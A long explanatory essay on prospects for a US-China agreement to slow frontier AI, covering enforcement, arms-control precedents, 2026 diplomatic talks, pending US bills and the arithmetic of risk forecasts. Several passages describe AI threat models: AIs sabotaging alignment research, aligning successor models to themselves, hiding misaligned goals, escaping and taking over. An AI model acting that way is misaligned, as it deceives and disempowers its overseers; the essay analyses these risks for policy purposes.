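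Plan A's remedy is to destroy the data centres built since the agreement began. Each country's new chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving coded permission from the other country. A credible threat of this kind would help a great deal in Gan's game. If the payoff for a cheat who was caught fell from 1 to 0, the critical window would fall to 4.4 months, and cooperation would be possible until about month 30.

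Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. They might need days to detect a violation and destroy the data centres, and by then the cheat could have copied its models and algorithms elsewhere. The victim would also know that if it destroyed the cheat's data centres, it would lose its own. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear strikes would here discourage the victim from enforcing the agreement. The victim would also have to accept the destruction of chip factories and robots, which by the late 2030s would make up most of the physical economy, because otherwise the cheat could quickly rebuild. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but governments would have to trust AI with the decision before they knew it was safe to do so.

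Davidson's other proposal is to stop adding chips and let capability rise slowly through better software. But secret projects can steal software more easily than chips, and this approach gives up extra compute that would let developers use less efficient but safer designs, such as models that reason in text people can read. Davidson is unsure which approach is better, but would begin by limiting chips, because governments could allow more later and would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. *Additional research for Plan A*, by one of Plan A's authors, lists a version of this among the ideas worth studying and says it would be easier to enforce.

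Gan's equations give another reason to limit chips. If compute did not grow (γ = 0), the follower would need about 15 months to catch up with a frozen frontier, no matter how long the pause had lasted. Limiting chips matters even more for the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, which could last for decades, because the response window would eventually shrink to almost nothing if compute kept growing.

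## What rival governments have agreed, on weapons and on AI

Negotiators designed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to give other governments time to act if Iran tried to build a bomb. Before the deal, Iran could have produced enough uranium for a bomb in two or three months. The deal's limits stretched this to about a year. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and about a year later Iran began to exceed the limits.

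Rivals have made few agreements of this kind, partly because the inspections that prove compliance can also expose a country to attack, as Coe and Vaynman argued. These seven cases, including one failed proposal, show how such agreements have worked and ended.

| Agreement | Years of talks | Means of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, for international control of nuclear energy | 1946–48 | International ownership and inspection (proposed) | Never adopted |
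| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969–71 | None | Still in force, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| INF Treaty, on intermediate-range missiles | 1981–87 | Inspections, resident monitors at missile plants, satellites | US withdrew in 2019, citing Russian cheating |
| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons | 1982–91 | Inspections, data exchanges, satellites | Expired on schedule in 2009 |
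| Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | 1986–87 | National reports, measurements of the air | Still in force, with nearly all the original chemicals phased out |
| New START, the successor to START I | 2009–10 | Up to 18 inspections a year by each side, data exchanges, satellites | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; expired in February 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2013–15 | International inspectors, cameras, seals | US withdrew in 2018 |

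### An offer to a country that was behind

The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for an AI treaty, because it tried to stop a race before a second country had the weapon. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed at the United Nations that an international authority should control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union replied that the United States should give up its bombs first and that controls could follow. Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

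The Soviet objection was much like the one Salib expects from Beijing. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its research while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Better terms might not have helped, since Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme the previous August.

Agreement looks more promising for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, for two reasons. Soviet leaders had no reason to fear losing control of the bomb to the bomb itself, and they could find their own uranium, whereas China cannot yet make enough advanced chips. But Americans were also confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to find uranium. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, thought a shortage of good ore would help delay a Soviet bomb for up to 20 years, though the Soviet Union built one in four.

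### Cheating, with and without inspectors

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded the weapons programme that the convention banned. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, because the convention gave nobody the right to inspect. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

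This is the best historical evidence for McBride and Thierer's claim that some governments will sign a ban and ignore it. It also counts against Scher's plan to rely on whistleblowers, because a secret shared by so many people lasted about 15 years. The rewards and asylum that Scher proposes might have exposed it sooner, though the Soviet Union made it very hard for anyone with secrets to leave.

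President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat who defected in 1992, later said that he and his colleagues had never believed the programme had ended. If his account is right, the Soviet Union was partly racing against a programme that no longer existed. The Biological Weapons Convention gave Moscow no way to confirm that the Americans had stopped.

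The INF Treaty, by contrast, included inspections. Soviet governments had refused them on their territory for decades, but Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them in 1987. His willingness made American officials nervous, and they dropped their own demand for inspections anywhere at any time, which would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American sites. The final treaty still stationed Soviet monitors outside a missile plant in Utah, and American monitors outside one at Votkinsk in Russia, for 13 years. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles.

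Chatham House says China "cannot accept" intrusive checks. An observer in 1984 could have said the same of the Soviet Union, but Gorbachev later accepted inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Xi may not do the same, but the Soviet case shows that a refusal can depend on who is in charge. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned, and the United States says Russia tested a banned cruise missile some years later. Russia might have done so even if inspections had continued, since inspectors never had access to every site.

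The parties to the Montreal Protocol can detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere. From about 2013, somebody in eastern China was again producing CFC-11, which the protocol had phased out. Atmospheric scientists reported the rise in emissions in 2018, the Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell. The five-year delay did limited harm, because the ozone layer changes slowly and nobody could use CFC-11 to dominate a rival. Monitoring an AI agreement would be almost useless if it took that long to detect cheating.

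Countries also joined the protocol because joining was fairly cheap. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. Countries that agreed to halt frontier AI could similarly deny chips to those that stayed out. It is less clear whether they would have a substitute to offer. If Tegmark is right that controllable "tool AI" could provide most of what people want, governments would give up much less by agreeing to a halt than if only superintelligence could provide it.

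### How long talks take, and how agreements end

The INF talks took six years and the START I talks took nine. If AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028, which is Kokotajlo's median forecast, negotiations at that pace would finish far too late.

But most of those years were spent waiting for a government to want a deal. Soviet negotiators walked out of the INF talks in November 1983 and did not return for 15 months. The treaty took 14 months once Gorbachev and President Reagan came close to a wider agreement at Reykjavik in October 1986. New START took about a year, partly because the negotiators could reuse inspection methods from START I. The main Montreal negotiations took nine months and followed a general convention that governments had signed in 1985. A fast AI deal is therefore possible if both leaders want one and somebody has already worked out the inspections, but neither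 condition holds at present.

The Plan A team thinks its agreement is more likely to collapse openly than to be defeated by a secret project, and the arms-control record fits this. Iran was complying when the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal. The United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014 but did not leave until 2019. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, because relations broke down over the war in Ukraine. No country gained a decisive advantage by cheating in any of these cases.

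Aschenbrenner objected that an AI treaty would lack the margin of safety that large arsenals gave nuclear treaties. Past agreements cannot refute this objection, because no government has ever tried to verify a ban on something that could let one country dominate the others within months.

None of the American treaties with Moscow limited Chinese weapons. China has declined to join such talks on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller, and in July 2024 it suspended its own nuclear talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* describes China as habitually resisting bilateral negotiations wherever it thinks it is behind. But China and the United States both signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996. Although neither has ratified it and it has never entered into force, neither announced another test in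 the following 25 years.

### Restraint without a treaty

Countries have also passed up valuable technologies without negotiating at all. Grace lists examples to rebut the idea that slowing a technology would be radical or unheard of:

- American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide.
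- Public concern has held back nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering.
- In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California.
- Almost nobody has tried to clone humans or edit the genes of babies. A scientist in China who did edit babies' genes went to prison.

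Her most interesting case is human reproduction, because cloning and genetic modification could make a country more competitive, and yet countries barely pursue them and did not need to coordinate. (Some European states have signed a protocol against cloning. At the United Nations, an attempt at a worldwide treaty ended in 2005 with a non-binding declaration.)

Cloning is a poor match for frontier AI, though. A country that cloned its best scientists would wait 25 years for results, while a better AI model earns money within weeks. Many people find cloning repugnant but use AI at work. No general has argued that the first country to clone people would rule the world, so a government that abstains has little to fear from one that does not.

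In some of her other examples, one country held back while another went ahead. France banned fracking, and the United States became the world's largest producer of natural gas. Germany closed its nuclear power stations while China built dozens. These cases count against the assumption that a government always takes whatever advantage a technology offers. But someone worried about China needs evidence that rivals will hold back together, and these cases provide none.

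The Asilomar pause is the closest precedent for what AI companies discuss. A small group of experts stopped voluntarily, worked out precautions and resumed within a couple of years. But the pause was limited to scientists who published their work. In the same years, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat to use the new genetic methods for weapons.

Grace concludes more generally that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. She notes that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Her conclusion was a fair guess about AI too when she wrote this in December 2022, but it is harder to believe after a single company raised $65 billion in one round. Still, she needs only the modest claim that people make choices about technology, which the examples support.

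### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, the talks failed partly because the Americans wanted to focus on technical matters, while the Chinese preferred a broader discussion. Seth Center, who led the American team, complained that China's "scripted" diplomacy does not suit a subject that changes so quickly. The Americans also struggled to work out whom to negotiate with, because several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI.

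That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was their first agreement on any limit on the use of AI. The promise was easy to make, since neither government had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine, and it included no way to check compliance.

Official talks then lapsed. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* records that Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' views, calls the promise of the new channels "uncertain". American officials hoped to hold a round of talks before Xi's visit to Washington in September, and to set up a working group of technical experts with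 the authority to negotiate. After many delays, AI instead became one item in trade talks between the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng.

The September summit produced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but no working group. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Two months later, the leaders met again at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen, and they expect to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

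### The two sides' accounts

Each government published its own list of results from the September summit. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one, in which AI is seventh of eight items.

There is no joint text for the Shenzhen meeting in November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account. For the American side, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports how Bessent described the results in a television interview.

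| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: the talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| September: next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| September: incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| November: human control | The leaders agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi called for AI always to remain under human control |
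| Any limit on the pace of development | None | None |

The two governments have not agreed to any limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. The September lists set no limits on chips, training, research or the release of new models. The November pledge would restrict only how armed forces use AI, so an army could comply fully while its country's laboratories raced to build superintelligence.

The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence" because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Super Intelligence Dialogue is therefore about AI in general, and its name does not mean that the two governments are discussing AI that far exceeds humans. The White House announced that both countries had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list kept the old one.

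The November accounts differ more seriously. Bessent presented the military pledge as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, but Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention it. Xi's remark about human control covers all AI, but Xinhua attributes it to Xi alone and does not say that Trump accepted it. Bessent also gave two versions of the pledge in one interview. The first would involve humans in "any military decisions that SI makes". The second would involve them in launching any "major military operation", which would allow AI to conduct minor ones without them. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

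The incident channel is more concrete, because both governments have confirmed it in similar words. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States had proposed an alert system before the summit for AI incidents that threaten national security. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, a prompt warning might stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack. The channel can help only if both sides use it, and they have not always used existing channels. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's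 call.

Berkowitz mentions that some people compare the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests about six weeks later. They did not limit the number of their long-range missiles until 1972. A hotline can soon be followed by an agreement that sets limits, but in 1963 the two governments had already been discussing a test ban for years, and nobody has begun to negotiate a limit on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

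### What each government wants

Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, and added, "That is China's position also," according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi said at the White House that day that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took his remarks as a sign of some openness to boundaries.

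Trump was half right, because Xi wants safeguards but has not proposed that anyone slow down. When Amodei called for a global slowdown in September, Chinese state media denounced the idea as a ploy to delay China. Amodei also wanted to stop China from buying chipmaking equipment, which made his proposal easier to attack.

Bessent has been the most forthcoming American official. In a speech on 10 November, reported in Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, and warned against "illusions" about their differences. Ten days later he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on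 China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

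Meanwhile, China is building its own institutions. In July, China and 28 other countries formed the World Artificial Intelligence Co-operation Organisation, based in Shanghai. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators were arguing that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage. In September, China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, published an essay about the dangers of AI. He focused on political rumours spread by "hostile forces" and cyberweapons made using American models, and did not mention talks with the United States.

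The Chinese statement closest to a limit on development comes from Xue Lan, head of the state's expert committee on AI, who told state media that models should not be allowed to improve themselves continuously without human involvement. Such a rule could slow development a good deal without setting a speed, because recursive self-improvement is what would make progress so fast. It would also fit Bessent's aim of keeping human judgment in command of AI. However, Xue is an adviser, and neither government has proposed such a rule to the other. Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether the humans in a laboratory were making decisions or just approving whatever the AI suggested.

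It is hard to say how much weight to give Xi's more cooperative language. While Trump rejects limits, Xi can call for cooperation without having to accept any himself, much as an AI company can promise to pause if everyone else does. An American offer would test him, but the United States has not made one so far. China used to demand looser chip controls as a condition for talking about AI. An adviser to the Chinese government said in September that it may no longer feel the need to, because Chinese companies' models have improved so much. That would remove one obstacle to negotiation, but if China is more confident about its models, it may also see less reason to accept limits. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University, thought that concrete joint steps "might also need some accident or crisis".

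### Whether the United States could keep a promise to slow down

If a future US president agreed to limit frontier AI, China would have reason to doubt that the next president would honour the agreement. The United States abandoned the Iran nuclear deal, to which China was also a party.

The Iran deal was easy to leave because President Obama never submitted it to the Senate. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which is hard to get. Ratification would not fully protect an agreement, since presidents have withdrawn from ratified treaties, including the INF Treaty, without asking the Senate again.

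An American law limiting AI development would last longer, because a president cannot repeal a law alone. The government would also need a law to make private companies comply, although the export-control order against two Anthropic models in June showed that a president already has some power over particular models. That order did not show that a president can stop a company from training a new model in the United States, and a company ordered to stop could challenge the order in court.

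*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals by members of Congress. Each would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they could slow development:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
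- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also station government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways.

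Requiring approval before release would do little to slow a race towards superintelligence, because a company can use a model for its own research without releasing it, and recursive self-improvement would probably begin that way. A bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress would require even less. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

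Only the SAFE AI Act would give a president clear power to carry out an agreement on pace. Its resident evaluators would also help, because the government needs to know what American companies are doing before it can honestly declare it. But the draft would permit limits without requiring them, so a president who wanted to race could leave the power unused.

Even a law that required limits would depend on a president to enforce it. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or see it banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but Trump postponed enforcement for a year while he arranged a sale. The Chinese government would remember that a president can set aside a technology law when it suits him. It might trust inspectors in American data centres more than an act of Congress, since the inspectors would at least notice if enforcement stopped.

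None of the three proposals is law, and any that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Trump could veto a new version, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it at the first opportunity, in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, about five months before Kokotajlo's median forecast for when AI will take over AI research.

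## How forecasts build in an answer about negotiation

A law like the SAFE AI Act or an agreement with China would affect when superintelligence arrives and how dangerous it is, so anyone forecasting these has to assume something about whether governments will act. An unconditional forecast weights every possible future by its probability, including those in which governments slow AI down. A conditional forecast covers only the futures in which some condition holds, such as no coordinated slowdown. The two can differ by years or by tens of percentage points, and forecasters often don't say which kind they are giving.

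Surveys have the same problem. In a 2023 survey cited in MIRI's treaty paper, AI researchers estimated when human-level AI would arrive if scientific activity continued without major negative disruption. One respondent might think this condition excludes a treaty banning AI research, while another might think it excludes only wars and disasters. When a question about the chance of human extinction by 2100 has no condition attached, respondents have to make even more assumptions of their own. Two people who agree exactly about the danger of a race can give different answers because only one expects a treaty.

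Forecasters who extend trends also assume that nobody will interrupt those trends. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of his 80,000 Hours interview, he relies partly on growth in AI companies' revenue and in the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Assuming no interruption makes little difference to this date, because even in Plan A the deal doesn't come until 2029. It would matter much more to a forecast for 2035.

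### Two scenarios from one group

The AI Futures Project published its first scenario, *AI 2027*, in 2025. The text that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum calls the scenario a best guess about the future, and that guess includes a race. The leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, wants to beat China and its American competitors. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts to merge its best AI researchers into a single project, and in February 2027 it steals one of OpenBrain's models.

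The story splits into two endings after OpenBrain finds signs that its newest AI is working against it. In one, the company carries on and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, it goes back to a safer design and still stays ahead of China, and a few people end up with power that nobody can take away. Neither ending includes an agreement between the two countries to slow down before superintelligence arrives. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* describes the fatal ending as the one the authors expected, and the other as a "hail mary pass" rather than a strategy.

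*AI 2027* assumes a race from the start, so it does not show that a race is inevitable. Its technical and political predictions should be judged separately. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write the scenario, credits it with predicting how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI research that year, but dozens of Chinese developers were still competing. The forecasters' good record on technology is therefore weak evidence about what governments will do.

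The same group made its political assumption explicit in Plan A. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that *AI 2027* had followed the most likely course at each step, whereas Plan A assumes that the government does what the team recommends. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 with the deal and in 2030 without it.

The ten years between these dates are not an estimate of how much time a treaty would gain. The authors chose 2030 partly because they had already set a scenario in 2027 and wanted to show their uncertainty by using another year. It is also the median forecast of Thomas Larsen, who led the project, though Kokotajlo expects superintelligence sooner. The later date depends on when the governments in the story decide to restart.

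Even so, the two dates show how poorly a single date can describe a forecast. The authors estimate a 5 to 20 percent chance of something like Plan A. If superintelligence were certain to arrive in 2030 without such a deal and in 2040 with one, the average date would fall between mid-2030 and 2032, which matches neither outcome. The median would stay at 2030 even as the chance of a deal rose from 5 to 45 percent, then jump to 2040 once a deal became more likely than not.

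### The arithmetic of risk

If q is the probability of a coordinated slowdown, the overall risk of catastrophe is

R = q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₂

where r₁ is the risk with a slowdown and r₂ is the risk without one.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives numbers for both in a worked example. In the example, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from fully automating coding to dominating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This period, the takeoff, carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The risk falls to about 40 percent under a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors with the same access as employees estimate the danger at each company and the government sets the maximum allowed.

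These figures are judgements that the team gives "for the sake of example", and it says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. The 40 percent is for a regime that the United States runs alone while staying ahead of China, so it is only a proxy for the risk under an agreement. Kokotajlo's figure for Plan A is lower, roughly 15 percent. The table shows the overall risk with each of these figures, keeping the risk without a slowdown at 75 percent.

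| Chance of a slowdown (q) | Overall risk if a slowdown leaves 40 percent | Overall risk if a slowdown leaves 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 73 percent | 72 percent |
| 20 percent | 68 percent | 63 percent |
| 50 percent | 57.5 percent | 45 percent |

When a slowdown is unlikely, its quality hardly affects the overall risk. If the chance of a slowdown is 5 percent, replacing a mediocre regime with Plan A lowers the overall risk by about one percentage point, compared with 12.5 points if the chance is 50 percent.

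People who give the same total can also disagree in ways that matter for policy. Suppose two people both put the risk at 60 percent. One thinks the risk is 40 percent with a slowdown and 75 percent with a race, and gives a slowdown a 43 percent chance. The other thinks a slowdown is impossible and a race carries a 60 percent risk. Only the first person's estimates give a strong reason to support negotiation. Someone would have to ask each of them for all three numbers to find out whether they disagree about AI or about diplomacy.

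Gan also uses the worked example's figures, which he calls judgements, to set up his model of how long an agreement could hold. In the model, a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, and a 24-month pause that both countries keep lowers this to 6.7 percent. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the same pause leaves a risk of 26 percent. A reader who saw the 80 percent in Gan's paper and the 75 percent in the original post might think that two studies had independently reached similar conclusions, but Gan based his model on the post's figures.

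### Comparing futures that differ in other ways

The difference between a forecast conditional on a deal and one conditional on no deal may not measure the deal's benefit. Governments are more likely to agree when AI looks dangerous, so the futures with a deal may be more dangerous to begin with.

Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the alarming one, a deal has a 40 percent chance of happening and would lower the risk from 90 percent to 50. In the calm one, a deal has a 10 percent chance and would lower the risk from 60 percent to 30. The average risk is then 46 percent in futures with a deal and 72 percent in futures without one, a difference of 26 points. But a deal lowers the risk by 40 points in the alarming world and 30 in the calm one, an average of 35. Comparing futures with and without a deal understates its benefit because most deals happen in the alarming world, where the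 risk is higher either way.

Nor are a treaty and an unrestricted race the only possibilities. In AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, the team says it has been using the labels Plan A, B, C and D to keep different strategies apart. As Mowshowitz summarises them:

- Plan A is a coordinated slowdown with China.
- Plan B is to sabotage rival projects to buy time.
- Plan C is for the leader to spend its lead on safety.
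- Plan D is to race to superintelligence.

He adds Plan S, a complete shutdown.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, matches similar plans to different levels of political will. They range from a strong international agreement, which needs the most political will, to a few worried employees doing what they can inside a company that is racing. He expects the risk of an AI takeover to be greater when there is less political will.

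Intermediate plans can matter more to the overall risk than the best plan. Suppose Plan A has a 10 percent chance of happening and leaves a 15 percent risk, an American safety-case regime has a 30 percent chance and leaves a 40 percent risk, and otherwise the race continues with a 75 percent risk. The overall risk is 58.5 percent. Replacing Plan A with the race would raise it to 64.5 percent, while replacing the American regime with the race would raise it to 69 percent, because that regime is three times as likely as Plan A. Greenblatt, who worked on Plan A, thinks it is unlikely to happen but worth pushing for, partly because incomplete or badly executed versions would still help.

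### Why safety work needs restraint

The case for expecting a slowdown to lower risk is that safety research takes time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, develops it in a 2026 essay, part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He distinguishes three things that developers need: progress in safety, the ability to judge how dangerous a system is, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold back when a system is too dangerous. Progress in safety comes too late if developers build the next generation of AI before they can make it safe. This remains true even if AI does most of the research, because the AI still needs some time to finish.

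Carlsmith thinks arguments about restraint sometimes do not directly address this point. Someone who accepts that in some realistic cases humanity survives only by slowing down, and who still rejects slowing down, is in effect planning to die in those cases. The argument will not persuade anyone who thinks such cases are unrealistic. It is also a stronger argument for being able to slow down than for slowing down today.

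Delay would postpone the benefits of safe superintelligence, which might cure diseases or prevent other catastrophes. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75 percent of people die each year, and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is about 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by a minimum somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. If Plan A cut that risk from the worked example's 75 percent to Kokotajlo's 15 percent over ten years, the risk would fall by an average of six percentage points a year. Later years would probably reduce it less than early ones, so the average doesn't show when to stop delaying.

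According to Carlsmith, Nick Bostrom argues that if we consider only people alive today, a delay of more than a few years is hard to justify even when the initial danger is very high, because what matters is how quickly the danger falls. Carlsmith gives future generations much more weight and would accept a longer delay. On both views, the case for a deal depends on how fast alignment research can go.

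### Whether AI will do the work in time

A forecaster can expect no deal and still be optimistic by assuming that AI will solve alignment during the race. OpenAI's leaders expect to need automated researchers to solve alignment, and Plan A relies on them too. Whether this could work depends on how much time a race would leave and whether developers could trust the AI's work.

In Gan's model, the AIs most able to help with alignment would have the least time to do so. AI takes about 15 months of an 18-month takeoff to get halfway up the capability scale and only three more to reach the top. He assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks extra time is worth more late in the takeoff, because the AIs available by then are smarter.

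Whether a laboratory can trust its AIs is a separate problem. The AI Futures Project warns that AIs may become able to sabotage research and to align the next model to themselves instead of to people. Sabotage is harder to plan around than slow research because the laboratory may not notice it.

In a comment quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares of MIRI predicts that even under Plan A, people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he doubts people would listen. Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow, so learning how to make automated ones safe is worth serious effort even if alignment is difficult.

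A race would also be much safer if AI became good at alignment research before it became good at building more capable AI.

There is some reason to expect the opposite order. A researcher can usually tell whether a new training method works by testing the model it produces. But Kokotajlo points out that an alignment method can appear to work and then fail, because a capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needs to. People checking alignment research may therefore have no reliable score to judge it by.

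Doubts about automated research are a reason to expect more risk with or without a deal. But with a deal, researchers who discovered a failure could stop and start again. Kokotajlo expects this to happen several times on the way to superintelligence, and thinks a few months would probably not be enough. He finds it plausible that, given a decade, a billion honest AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed could solve alignment in a few years.

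### How expecting no deal can prevent one

People who expect talks to fail have less reason to prepare for them. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, notes that global coordination is famously hard and slow, and that knowing this might incline people not to try at all.

Verification is the clearest case where a pessimistic forecast can help cause the failure it predicts. The Plan A team thinks its monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. If officials decide in 2026 that a deal is too unlikely to justify the work, a president who wants one in 2029 will have no reliable way to check what China's data centres are doing. The talks may then fail for that reason, which would make the officials' forecast look correct.

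Expectations can also change what each government does while it waits. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if a country rushes to build superintelligence, 60 percent if its rival builds it first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Suppose the risk from rushing is 50 percent whatever the rival does. A government that cares only about survival should then hold back unless it thinks the rival is more than 80 percent likely to rush. Holding back carries a 45 percent risk if the rival is 70 percent likely to rush, and a 55 percent risk if the rival is 90 percent likely to. Two governments with the same fears could therefore race or hold back, depending on what their analysts had told them about each other.

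A forecast about China can affect how much risk American regulation allows. The AI Futures Project suggests setting the maximum risk for American companies at the level the United States could achieve if other countries did not regulate adequately. It would tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China accelerated. Adjusting the limit in response to what China does is reasonable, but if officials relaxed it only because they expected China to accelerate, they could give Beijing a reason to do so.

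The value of preparing for a deal depends on how much preparing raises the chance of one, and that increase can be substantial even when the chance is low. With the figures above, each percentage point added to q lowers the overall risk by 0.35 to 0.6 points, so raising the chance of a deal from 5 to 7 percent is worth as much as raising it from 50 to 52 percent. But a low starting chance may mean that it is hard to change.

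Some evidence suggests that it can change. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that until recently the AI companies' stated plan was essentially to race, and that he was greatly encouraged by the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* and the companies' support for it. To critics who say America or China "would never do it", Mowshowitz replies, "Not with that attitude," and tells them to work out an alternative if they are right.

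However, optimism about negotiation has limited influence on governments. Trump rejected limits on AI because he thinks the United States is winning, and more hopeful forecasts of diplomacy would not change that. China's leaders are also unlikely to base their decisions on American forecasts. Vice President Vance has read *AI 2027*, but the administration's policy was still to win the race.

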